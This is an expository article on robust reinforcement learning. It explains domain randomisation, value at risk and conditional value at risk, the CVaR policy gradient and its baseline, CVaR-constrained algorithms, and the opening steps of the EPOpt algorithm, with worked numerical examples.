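# Training policies to withstand changed environments: EPOpt, conditional value at risk and distributionally robust reinforcement learning

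## Why a policy trained in one environment fails in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers often train the program in a simulator, since a physical robot is slow and breaks easily. The trained program then has to work on the real machine, or in the same simulator after a change of mass or friction, and it often fails. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train for such changes.

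One family of methods trains on many perturbed copies of the simulator and improves the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the overall average. The best-known version for deep neural networks is Ensemble Policy Optimization, which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced in *EPOpt* (2016). A neighbouring field, distributionally robust reinforcement learning, maximises expected return under the worst distribution in a permitted set. The two approaches are equivalent in some settings but not in others.

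### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For a robot, the state might be its joint angles and velocities, the action its motor torques, and the policy a neural network with weights θ.

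An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or a terminal event such as a fall. The sequence of states and actions is the trajectory τ, and the return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The return differs from episode to episode, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximises its expected value, J(θ) = E[R(τ)].

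Policy-gradient methods do this by hill climbing: estimate the gradient of J with respect to θ, take a small step along it, repeat. The estimate rests on a piece of algebra. Write p(τ; θ) for the probability of a trajectory, which is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of every action and every transition along the way. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ; θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ],

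where the sum runs over all trajectories. The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and only the action probabilities in that sum contain θ. The transition terms have gradient zero and drop out:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

Nobody has to differentiate the physics, or even know it. The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits to Williams (1992). It runs an episode under the current policy, computes the return, and shifts θ so that the actions in the episode become more probable in proportion to that return. (A common refinement weights each action only by the rewards that come after it.)

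The estimate is right on average but noisy, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives this noise as the reason why REINFORCE may need a great many episodes. The standard remedy is to subtract a constant b, the baseline, from every return. This leaves the average estimate where it was, because

E[ b ∇log p(τ; θ) ] = b Σ ∇p(τ; θ) = b ∇ Σ p(τ; θ) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all trajectories add up to one whatever θ is, so their sum has no slope.

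A one-step example shows how much subtracting a baseline can help. Let a policy choose between two actions with probability ½ each, with returns 102 and 100, and let θ be the log-odds of the first action. Then ∇log π is +½ for the first action and −½ for the second. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is +51 half the time and −50 the other half, which averages to 0.5. With a baseline of 101, the estimate is exactly 0.5 for both actions. That baseline is the average return. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) finds that the long-run average reward is the constant baseline that minimises variance as the gradient estimate approaches its unbiased limit. The proof that a baseline adds no bias requires the sum to cover every possible trajectory. A method that learns only from the bad episodes breaks that condition, so its choice of baseline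 can bias the gradient.

### A hopper with the wrong mass

This procedure fits a policy to one transition kernel. One example is a policy for the hopper, a standard simulated robot with a torso, one leg and three motorised joints that moves in a vertical plane. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' version, the reward at each step is the forward velocity, minus a small penalty for torque, plus 1 for staying up. The episode ends if the torso sinks below a set height or pitches too far.

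The torso mass in the simulator may be wrong. A crude calculation of the effect treats the hopper as a single lump, rounds gravity to 10, and has the leg push upward with a force of 120 for 0.2 seconds. With a mass of 6, the value used in training, the hopper leaves the ground at speed (120/6 − 10) × 0.2 = 2. If the mass is actually 5, it leaves at 2.8 and rises about twice as high, and if the mass is 7, it leaves at about 1.4 and rises about half as high. The robot then lands at the wrong moment and probably at the wrong angle, in states that rarely or never occurred in training, and the next push starts from there. The real hopper policy receives joint positions and velocities and can correct for some of this, but it learned its corrections at mass 6. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over at even slightly different masses.

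Besides lack of practice, policies fail because optimisation selects for the simulator's mistakes. A policy's simulated return is its real return plus an error. The optimiser ranks policies by the sum alone, so a policy can rank first because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Suppose a thousand candidate policies all have a real return of 50, and the simulator misjudges each by some amount between −10 and +10. Even if the search works correctly, the winner will score close to 60 in simulation but have a real return of 50.

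In *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) call this problem simulation optimisation bias. They argue that any policy search method will exploit a simulator's flaws when these offer a "virtual" improvement, and note that Hobbs and Hepenstal had already proved the same optimistic bias for linear programs with errors in their coefficients. Deep networks probably worsen this bias because they can represent policies that depend on very fine details of the simulator.

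Better measurement helps up to a point. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, observe that model parameters come from data, experience or a designer's hand, so that a strategy's actual performance often departs from what the designer expected. Some quantities will not hold still either. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list friction that varies with speed, joints that wear, and batteries whose voltage drops under load and takes the available torque down with it. They separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's expected return between the two. The first can never close completely. The second can be small all the same, if the policy tolerates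 the difference. (A small performance gap is not enough by itself, though: a hopper that falls over at once in both places has a gap of zero.)

A policy that scores well because of a modelling error will pass any test that contains the same error, so testing in the training simulator cannot expose the problem. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that running such a policy on hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments, and recommends that evaluations report robustness to changes outside those conditions. A simulated score alone, however high, is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe to use near people.

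### Training on many models

If one simulator is wrong in an unknown way, one can train on many. Call each fully specified environment a model, for instance the hopper with a torso mass of 6.4 and a certain friction. The environment in which the policy will finally run is the target environment. Before training, the engineer chooses a source distribution, a probability distribution over models that expresses what the target might be like. Domain randomisation then maximises the average return over that distribution:

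maximise over θ: E over models m of J(θ, m),

where J(θ, m) is the expected return of the policy in model m. In practice the program draws a model at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed until the end, and updates the policy as usual. The policy-gradient formula needs no change, because the draw of the model is one more random event whose probability does not contain θ. The policy does not receive the drawn parameters as an input and has to cope without them.

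*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the dominant answer to the reality gap, used in the hope that a broad enough range of simulations will include the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with contributing to dexterous manipulation by robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. However, *Physical AI* notes that randomisation covers only the parameters somebody chose to randomise. A policy can also perform well on average and still fail regularly in some part of the distribution.

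### Where the variation in returns comes from

If a hopper trained this way collects a return of 3,000 in one episode and 400 in the next, the drop may have any of three causes.

Two training episodes can differ for three reasons. First, the environment may have behaved differently by chance, for example through a different starting posture or a random disturbance. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, calls this aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even when the model is known perfectly. Second, the policy may have acted differently. The networks of Rajeswaran and colleagues output an average torque for each joint, and the program adds normally distributed noise, which the policy gradient needs to compare actions. An operator can usually switch this noise off after training. Third, the episodes may have come from different models,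 for example one with a light torso and one with a heavy torso. This variation represents what the engineer doesn't know about the target environment. Rigter calls this epistemic uncertainty, and data about the target reduce it.

The variance of the return splits accordingly:

Var(R) = average over models of Var(R | m) + Var over models of J(θ, m).

The first term is the variance caused by chance and action noise, and the second is the variance caused by not knowing which model is correct. If two models are equally likely, with expected returns of 100 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10 within each, the first term is 100 and the second is 400. Weighing the torso might remove the second term, but it will not reduce the first.

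Whether to guard against a wrong model or against random bad luck depends on the use. Rigter points out that when a policy runs many times in the same environment, its lucky and unlucky episodes average out, so a wrong model is the main danger. A medical treatment plan is different because each patient goes through it only once. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses both dangers by applying CVaR to the total return, which varies with both the unknown model and the random transitions. However, it is impossible to tell from a single bad episode which of the two caused it, and an algorithm that sorts episodes by return will mix them.

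### Best average, best worst case, or something between

A policy can be scored in each model by its expected return there, which leaves aside for now how returns vary by chance within a model. There are then at least three reasonable objectives. Domain randomisation maximises the average score over the models, while classical robust control maximises the score in the worst model. A third option is to fix a risk level α and maximise the average score over the worst fraction α of models.

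The table gives invented returns for three hopper policies on five equally likely torso masses. Policy A takes long, fast hops, policy B shuffles, and policy C hops at a moderate pace. With α = 0.4, the worst fraction is the worst two of the five models.

| Policy | Mass 3 | Mass 4.5 | Mass 6 | Mass 7.5 | Mass 9 | Average | Worst | Average of worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | **78** | 20 | 45 |
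| B | 50 | 52 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52.8 | **50** | 51 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 69 | 40 | **55** |

Each aim leads to a different policy. Policy A has the best average but nearly always falls when the torso is heavy. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) warns that the policy with the highest expected utility over unknown parameters may risk intolerably poor performance, and that one might accept a lower average to avoid this. Policy B scores 10 points higher than C in the worst model but more than 16 points lower on average. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) criticizes worst-case analysis because it may produce an overly conservative policy.

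The worst-case aim needs only a list of possible models, not their probabilities, which suits an engineer who has no sound basis for assigning them. But the result then depends on which extreme models are on the list. If we add a sixth model with a torso so heavy that every policy scores 5, the three policies tie, and the worst case can no longer be used to choose between them.

Rajeswaran and colleagues adopt the average over the worst fraction α of models as a "softer version" of the worst-case objective. At α = 1 it is the plain average, and with five equally likely models α = 0.2 gives the worst case. The drawback is that the result depends on the models' probabilities. If mass 9 has a probability of 1 per cent instead of 20, with the rest spread evenly over the other four, policy A wins on the worst 40 per cent too, with about 79 against 71 for C. The choice of α matters as much. With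 equal probabilities, the average of the worst three models already favours A, with about 63 against 62.

The two worst models depend on the policy. They are the lightest and the heaviest torso for A, the two lightest for B, and the two heaviest for C. Because the worst fraction changes with the policy, one cannot pick out a fixed set of hard cases before training, and the optimiser has to find the worst fraction again after every update.

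## Conditional value at risk and its gradient

The average over the worst two of five equally likely models can be found by sorting the models by return. The worst fraction is harder to define when models have unequal probabilities or tied returns. Optimising the policy also requires knowing how the average over the worst fraction changes with the policy. The definitions come from finance, where the random quantity is a profit or a loss. Here it is a return R whose distribution depends on the policy's weights θ. The formulas are the same whether R is the return of one episode or a policy's expected return in one model.

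### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return: the smallest number z for which P(R ≤ z) is at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns:

10, 20, 30, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100.

The mean return is 65. At α = 0.3, the worst 30% are the three lowest returns, so VaR is 30 and CVaR is (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20. At α = 0.1 or below, CVaR is the worst return, 10.

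VaR marks where the bad tail begins but does not depend on how bad the returns in that tail are. If the return of 10 became −1,000, VaR would still be 30, while CVaR would drop to about −317. This insensitivity is harmless when all failures are equally bad. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider VaR particularly useful where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle.

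Conventions differ between papers. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines VaR as the upper quantile, which is 60 in the example. Either 30 or 60 can serve as the VaR, because exactly three of the ten returns lie below any threshold between them, and CVaR is 20 either way. Much of the literature also measures costs instead of returns. The bad tail is then the upper one, and authors often quote a confidence level such as 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for the tail. Putting 0.95 into a formula for returns by mistake would average over the worst 95% of returns instead of the worst 5%.

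### Coherence, and the trouble with ties

VaR's second weakness is that it can make a combination of two risks look worse than the risks taken separately. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) lists them as convexity, monotonicity, positive homogeneity and translation equivariance. For returns, monotonicity means that a policy which does at least as well as another in every outcome scores at least as high. Translation equivariance means that adding 5 to every return adds 5 to the score, and positive homogeneity means that doubling every return doubles the score. Convexity is the condition for costs. For returns it becomes concavity, which means that a mixture of two returns must score at least as high as the same mixture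 of their separate scores. Concavity and positive homogeneity together ensure that the score of a sum is never below the sum of the scores.

VaR fails only this last condition. Suppose two robots work independently, each with a return of 0 with probability 0.2 and of 100 otherwise. At α = 0.3 each robot has a VaR of 100, because its probability of failure is below 0.3. But the probability that at least one of them fails is 0.36, so their total return has a VaR of 100, half the sum of their separate VaRs. The CVaR of each robot is (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 100)/0.3, or about 33, and the CVaR of the total is about 87, which is more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, about 67. Hau and colleagues note that banking regulators have adopted coherent measures such as CVaR as their standard.

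Many papers write CVaR as a conditional expectation, E[R | R ≤ VaR]. This is correct when the return has a continuous distribution, but it can be wrong when several outcomes tie. In the ten-returns example at α = 0.7, the seventh and eighth returns are both 90, so VaR is 90 and the condition R ≤ 90 includes eight returns instead of seven. Those eight average 56.25, while the correct CVaR, the average of the worst seven, is 51.4.

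The error can be much larger. Suppose a simulated robot reaches the time limit and collects 100 in 95 per cent of episodes, and falls at once and collects 0 in the rest. At α = 0.1, VaR is 100. Every episode satisfies R ≤ 100, so the conditional expectation is the ordinary mean, 95, which gives falls no extra weight. The true CVaR is 50, because the worst tenth of episodes is half falls and half successes.

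The correct definition counts only as much of the tied probability as fits into the tail. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting "the atom" of probability at VaR, and expresses CVaR as a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the outcomes strictly beyond it. At α = 0.7, six returns lie strictly below the VaR of 90 and average 45. Weighting that average by 6/7 and the VaR by 1/7 gives a CVaR of 51.4. Neither VaR nor the mean beyond it is a coherent risk measure, but the weighted average is. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) established coherence and other properties of CVaR for distributions with such atoms, including that of every finite batch of simulated episodes.

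### CVaR as a maximum and as a minimum

A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, handles ties automatically and needs no prior knowledge of VaR:

CVaR(R) = max over z of { z − E[(z − R)⁺] / α },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number z is a trial threshold, and E[(z − R)⁺] is the average shortfall below it. Raising z a little adds that amount to the first term and costs P(R < z)/α times that amount in the second. The expression therefore climbs as long as P(R < z) is below α and falls once it is above. The top lies at the α-quantile, so a search for the maximum finds VaR on the way.

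For the ten returns at α = 0.3:

| Threshold z | Average shortfall | z − shortfall/0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 3 | 20 |
| 45 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 60 | 12 | 20 |
| 70 | 16 | 16.7 |

Every threshold from 30 to 60 gives 20. For the robot that falls in 5 per cent of episodes, z = 100 gives 100 − 5/0.1 = 50, which is correct.

Rockafellar and Uryasev used the formula to compute VaR and optimise CVaR in one calculation. With a sample of N returns, one can replace each shortfall with a variable u that must be at least z − R and at least 0. If the returns depend linearly on the decisions, as a portfolio's profit depends on its holdings, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is very large.

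The other formula, the dual, searches over probabilities. Multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor w, the density ratio, chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to one. Then

CVaR(R) = min over w of E[wR], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

CVaR is thus the lowest mean that any reweighting can produce if it makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.3 the limit is 3.33, so no return in the example can have a probability above 1/3. The lowest mean comes from putting 1/3 on each of 10, 20 and 30 and nothing on the rest, which gives 20 for the third time. At α = 0.25 the largest permitted probability is 0.4. The returns 10 and 20 take 0.4 each, 30 takes the remaining 0.2, and CVaR is 18. (The conditional expectation would still give 20 here, because VaR is still 30.)

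A short argument shows that the minimum can never fall below the maximum. For any permitted w and any z,

E[wR] = z − E[w(z − R)] ≥ z − E[w(z − R)⁺] ≥ z − E[(z − R)⁺]/α.

The first step uses E[w] = 1 and the last uses w ≤ 1/α, so every reweighted mean is at least as large as every value of the first formula. The two are equal when z is VaR, w is 1/α on outcomes below VaR and 0 on outcomes above it, and outcomes equal to VaR get the remaining weight. The dual also explains why CVaR is coherent, since the mean under any one reweighting is linear in R, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. We can think of w as chosen by an adversary with limited power to change the probabilities, although this interpretation needs care in problems with many steps.

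### The gradient

These formulas evaluate a fixed policy. Improving the policy requires a gradient of CVaR with respect to θ, and the methods from finance do not give the right one. An investor's holdings change the profit in each state of the market but usually not the probability of that state. In reinforcement learning, changing θ changes the probabilities of the outcomes, because a different policy produces different trajectories. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) derived a CVaR gradient for this case in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*.

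Let f(r; θ) be the density of the return, −b the lowest possible return and ν the VaR, which also depends on θ. The tail has probability α whatever θ is:

∫ f dr = α, with the integral running from −b to ν.

Differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The left side changes because the density changes and because the upper limit ν moves, and the two effects must cancel:

∫ ∇f dr + f(ν) ∇ν = 0.

CVaR is the integral of r f over the same range, divided by α. Its derivative has the same two parts:

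∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ r ∇f dr + ν f(ν) ∇ν ].

The cancellation above allows us to replace f(ν)∇ν by −∫ ∇f dr:

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (r − ν) ∇f dr.

Finally ∇f = f ∇log f, the same identity that underlies the ordinary policy gradient, and therefore

∇CVaR = E[ (R − ν) ∇log f(R; θ) | R ≤ ν ].

Nobody can write down the density of a hopper's return, but Tamar and colleagues prove a general version that replaces ∇log f with the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the whole trajectory. The transition terms drop out of the score as before, leaving Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ). The proof is harder because the tail is now a region in a many-dimensional space. Its boundary moves only where the return equals VaR, so the same cancellation works. The theorem assumes that the return is bounded and has a continuous distribution, and that VaR and CVaR change smoothly with θ.

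The maximum formula gives the same answer more quickly. At the maximum, a small change in z has no first-order effect on the formula's value, so we can hold z at VaR and differentiate only the probabilities. The result is (1/α) E[(R − ν) × score], taken over the tail.

### Why the baseline has to be VaR

In the ordinary policy gradient, any constant can serve as the baseline because the scores of all trajectories average to zero. The scores of trajectories in the tail average to −f(ν)∇ν/α, which is zero only if VaR does not change, and a useful update usually changes VaR. Using a constant c other than ν as the baseline therefore shifts the gradient by (c − ν) f(ν)∇ν/α, and sampling more episodes does not remove this bias.

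Intuitively, this is because the tail always holds the same fraction of outcomes. When a policy makes one bad episode less likely, another episode from the edge of the tail, with a return equal to the VaR, ν, fills the gap. Avoiding an episode of return R therefore gains ν − R.

In the ten-returns example, VaR is 30, so the weights on the scores of the three worst episodes are 10 − 30 = −20, 20 − 30 = −10 and 30 − 30 = 0. An update makes the first episode less likely, makes the second less likely by half as much, and has no effect on the third. The other seven episodes have no influence. Without a baseline, the weights would be +10, +20 and +30, and gradient ascent would make all three bad episodes more likely. The overall mean of 65, a natural baseline for the ordinary policy gradient, would give weights of −55, −45 and −35. These have the right signs, but the return of 30 counts almost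 two thirds as much as the return of 10.

(With the upper quantile of 60 the weights would be −50, −40 and −30. If ten returns really are all that can happen, neither set is simply wrong. CVaR then has a kink in θ, because a tail that loses probability has to take in some of the 60, whereas a tail that gains probability pushes out some of the 30. With continuous returns there is no such gap.)

Tamar and colleagues illustrate the size of the error with a return that is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true CVaR gradient is 1. VaR is the median, θ, and the score is R − θ. Dropping the baseline gives

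E[ (R − θ) R | R ≤ θ ] = 1 − θ√(2/π) ≈ 1 − 0.8θ.

At θ = 10 this is about −7, so an optimiser would make the policy steadily worse. The direction is wrong for every θ above about 1.25. The appendix to their paper prints the opposite sign and so places the reversal at θ below −1.25, but the algebra gives a minus. The hopper's reward includes a bonus for every step upright, which makes most returns positive, and leaving out the baseline is harmful when returns are positive.

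### Estimating it from simulated episodes

Tamar and colleagues' estimator samples N episodes from the current policy and sorts them by return, lowest first. The return in position αN, rounded up, is the estimated VaR. For each episode with a return at or below that value, the estimator multiplies the episode's score by its return minus the estimated VaR. It then adds up the products and divides by αN.

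The quantile of a finite sample is a biased estimate of the true quantile, so the gradient estimate is biased too. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias is O(N^(−1/2)), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of episodes, N. The rate comes from the randomness of the cut-off. The fraction of episodes that falls below the true VaR has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/N). For α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, this is 0.7 percentage points, compared with a tail of 5 percentage points. The estimator is also consistent, meaning that it converges to the true gradient as N grows, but without the baseline it would converge to the wrong value.

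Gradient ascent with this estimator converges to a local optimum if the estimator's bias shrinks fast enough as the step size decreases. A constant batch size does not guarantee convergence, but a slowly growing one can. Tamar and colleagues show that with a step size of 1/i at iteration i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough, which is about 450 episodes at iteration 100 and 7,200 at iteration 10,000.

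A small α wastes most of the simulated episodes. With α = 0.01 and 200 episodes, the tail contains only two. The better one sets the estimated VaR, so its weight is zero and the whole update depends on the other episode.

Importance sampling reduces the waste. It makes bad episodes more common than they naturally are, and corrects for this by weighting each episode by its true probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. Tamar and colleagues alter the simulator's transitions:

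P̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−ω V(s′)),

where V(s′) estimates the return still to come from state s′, and ω controls the strength of the distortion. Suppose two next states are equally likely, with V = 0 and V = 1, and let ω = 1. The altered simulator moves to the worse state 73 per cent of the time. Each such move multiplies the episode's weight by 0.5/0.73 = 0.68, and each move to the better state multiplies it by 1.86. The policy's action probabilities are the same in both simulators and cancel.

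VaR needs the same correction, so the program adds up the weights of the sorted episodes in order until the total reaches the fraction α. Over long episodes the factors can multiply to extreme values, and a badly chosen ω could then add more noise than it removes. Tamar and colleagues therefore choose ω by minimising the variance on a trial batch. The method only works if the user can alter the simulator's transition probabilities.

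### A cautious Tetris player

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, using the usual 10-by-20 board and the seven standard pieces. They changed the scoring to reward a risky strategy. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so four lines cleared together scored four times as much as four cleared singly. To clear four at once, a player builds up the stack around an open column, called a well, and waits for a long piece to fill it. If that piece comes late, the stack may reach the top. Each game lasted at most 1,000 steps.

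The policy chose among placements with probabilities that depended on weighted board features. Both runs started from the same weights, obtained from a few rounds of ordinary policy gradient. One run then continued with the ordinary gradient and the other with the CVaR gradient, at α = 0.05 and with 1,000 episodes per update, so the tail contained 50 episodes each time.

The CVaR policy ended with a lower average score but a higher average over its worst 5 per cent of games, and a histogram of 10,000 games per policy shows fewer very low scores. Tamar and colleagues plot the scores but do not tabulate them, so it is hard to say how much lower the overall average was. The learned weights differed most in the feature that measures wells, and the CVaR policy avoided digging deep ones, which may explain the result. In a separate test at α = 0.01 with 200 episodes per update, importance sampling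 more than doubled the speed of convergence.

The agreement between the scores and the learned weights is good evidence that the gradient works. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the rules were the same in training and testing, and games differed only in the order of the pieces and the policy's random choice of placements. The batch size also stayed fixed, a case the convergence theorem does not cover. Tamar and colleagues were not trying to build a strong player, and they note that the best published Tetris results came from a different family of algorithms.

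### CVaR as a constraint

A policy trained on CVaR alone gets no credit for anything above VaR. If the seven best returns in the example each rose by 1,000, CVaR would still be 20. A compromise is to maximise the average return on condition that the tail is good enough:

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(R) ≥ b.

Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, developed this approach for investments and demonstrated it on a portfolio of S&P 100 stocks. They also proposed using several constraints at different risk levels to control the shape of the whole distribution. The user has to choose b as well as α, which requires knowing what return is tolerable in absolute terms.

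Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, brought the constrained problem to the policy gradient. They work with costs. In terms of returns, their method combines the objective and the constraint into one expression,

L = E[R] + λ ( z − E[(z − R)⁺]/α − b ),

which it maximises over θ and z and minimises over λ ≥ 0. The multiplier λ is the price of violating the constraint. The threshold z comes from the maximum formula and is a variable in its own right, so nobody has to sort the episodes. After each batch of N episodes the program makes three updates:

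- z rises if fewer than αN of the returns lie at or below it, and falls if more do.
- θ moves along the average of the scores, each multiplied by R, plus (λ/α)(R − z) if the episode lies in the tail.
- λ rises if the estimated CVaR is below b, and otherwise falls towards zero.

For the ten returns with z = 30, λ = 1 and b = 25, the weights on the three worst episodes are about −57, −13 and +30. The other seven episodes keep their returns of 60 to 100 as weights, so they still contribute to the gradient. CVaR is 20, which is below b, so λ rises and the next update puts more weight on the tail.

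The three updates are linked because the right z depends on θ and the right θ depends on λ. Chow and Ghavamzadeh give them step sizes that shrink at different rates, so that z updates fastest and λ slowest. For example, the step sizes at iteration i could be i^(−0.6) for z, i^(−0.8) for θ and 1/i for λ. By iteration 10,000, the step size for z would be about 40 times that for λ, and the step size for θ about 6 times. A convergence proof can then treat each slower quantity as constant while analyzing the faster ones. The drawback is slower convergence. Tamar and colleagues object that the slowest step size limits the speed of an earlier three-timescale method by Borkar and Jain, and they present their own method, which uses a single step size, as simpler and faster.

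Chow and Ghavamzadeh objected that the first version of Tamar and colleagues' paper covered only continuous distributions, gave a biased estimate of VaR, required whole trajectories and had no convergence proof. The 2015 version supplies the proof and bounds the bias. It still requires whole trajectories and covers only continuous distributions, although Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of smooth noise to discrete rewards, and had no trouble with the discrete scores of Tetris.

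Learning from whole trajectories is noisy when episodes are long, so Chow and Ghavamzadeh also built actor-critic versions. In these, a learned critic estimates the cost still to come, so the policy can change after every step. This requires adding to the state a number that starts at the VaR estimate and falls as costs accumulate. Its final value shows whether the episode landed in the tail and how deep. The critic adds a fourth timescale to the algorithm.

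Prashanth starts from Tamar and colleagues' gradient and puts the constraint on a cost separate from the one being minimised. One of his two algorithms simulates one episode per update and tracks VaR, CVaR, the policy and the multiplier on four timescales. The other uses batches and needs only two timescales, but the batches have to grow with the number of iterations, for the same reason as in Tamar and colleagues' theorem. His pseudocode weights the score by an average cost, but the gradient formula he quotes uses the episode's own cost, so an implementer should follow the formula. He reports no experiments. All these methods guarantee only a locally optimal policy, and Prashanth notes that finding the global optimum is intractable even when variance is the measure of risk.

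Chow and colleagues (2015) extended the 2014 work to a separate constraint cost and proved directly that treating z as a free variable does not change the problem. In terms of returns, the maximum formula gives a lower bound on the true CVaR at any z, so the constraint holds if some z gives a value of b or more. In the ten-returns example, even a poor threshold of 20 gives a lower bound of 16.7. Apart from sampling error, then, a wrong VaR estimate can make the constraint check too strict but never too lenient. However, it biases the direction of the policy gradient update.

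Chow and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithms on a problem in which a buyer sees a price that moves up or down at random and, at each step, either accepts it or pays to wait. The figures are costs, so lower is better, and CVaR is the average cost over the most expensive outcomes.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Variance | CVaR | Chance of exceeding the tolerated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary | 0.878 | 0.265 | 2.086 | 5.8% |
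| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.113 | 0.111 | 1.762 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, ordinary | 1.196 | 0.640 | 2.648 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, updated every step | 1.203 | 0.294 | 2.387 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, partly updated per episode | 1.217 | 0.375 | 2.389 | 2.6% |

With the policy gradient, the constraint raised the mean cost by 27 per cent and lowered CVaR by 16 per cent. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the buyer fears expensive outcomes. With the actor-critic versions, the constraint raised the mean cost by only about 1 to 2 per cent and lowered CVaR by roughly 10 per cent. The ordinary policy gradient, without the constraint, still had a lower mean cost and a lower CVaR than both of them, so in this small problem the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the choice of risk measure.

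The last column gives the chance of exceeding the tolerated cost, which CVaR does not control directly. In the actor-critic version that updates at every step, CVaR fell while this chance rose from 2.9 to 3.1 per cent. The rise is small and may be noise, but both changes can happen together, because a policy can have slightly more bad outcomes that are each much less severe. Chow and colleagues therefore also treat chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad outcome and are equivalent to constraints on VaR. A CVaR constraint is stricter than a chance constraint at the same level. For returns, CVaR never exceeds VaR, so a policy with a CVaR of at least b has a return below b with probability at most α. The reverse does not hold. The ten returns satisfy a chance constraint with b = 30 and α = 0.3, but their CVaR is only 20.

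## EPOpt: training on the worst episodes from an ensemble of simulators

The Tetris experiment kept the rules the same from game to game, but Rajeswaran and colleagues applied CVaR to simulated robots whose mass, friction and joints change from one episode to the next. Their algorithm, EPOpt, trains a policy on the worst episodes from an ensemble of simulators and also uses data from the target environment to correct the source distribution. Most of their experiments omit this correction.

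### One iteration

EPOpt starts from a source distribution over physical parameters, a policy, a number of episodes N and a risk level α. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Draw N sets of parameters from the source distribution. Each set defines one model.
2. Run one episode in each model with the current policy, recording states, actions and rewards.
3. Compute the discounted return of every episode and find the α-quantile of the N returns.
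4. Keep the episodes with returns at or below the quantile and discard the rest.
5. Pass the kept episodes to an ordinary policy-gradient method, which updates the policy once.

In the experiments N is 240, an episode lasts at most 1,000 time steps, and training usually takes 150 or 200 iterations. At α = 0.1 each update uses the worst 24 episodes to train the policy and the other 216 only to locate the quantile. A run of 200 iterations needs 48,000 simulated episodes. The policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

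Step 1 samples models regardless of how well the policy handles them. Difficult models make up a larger share only of the episodes kept in step 4. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this as adversarial training in which the program samples models more often if the policy handles them badly, which is not strictly true of the sampling.

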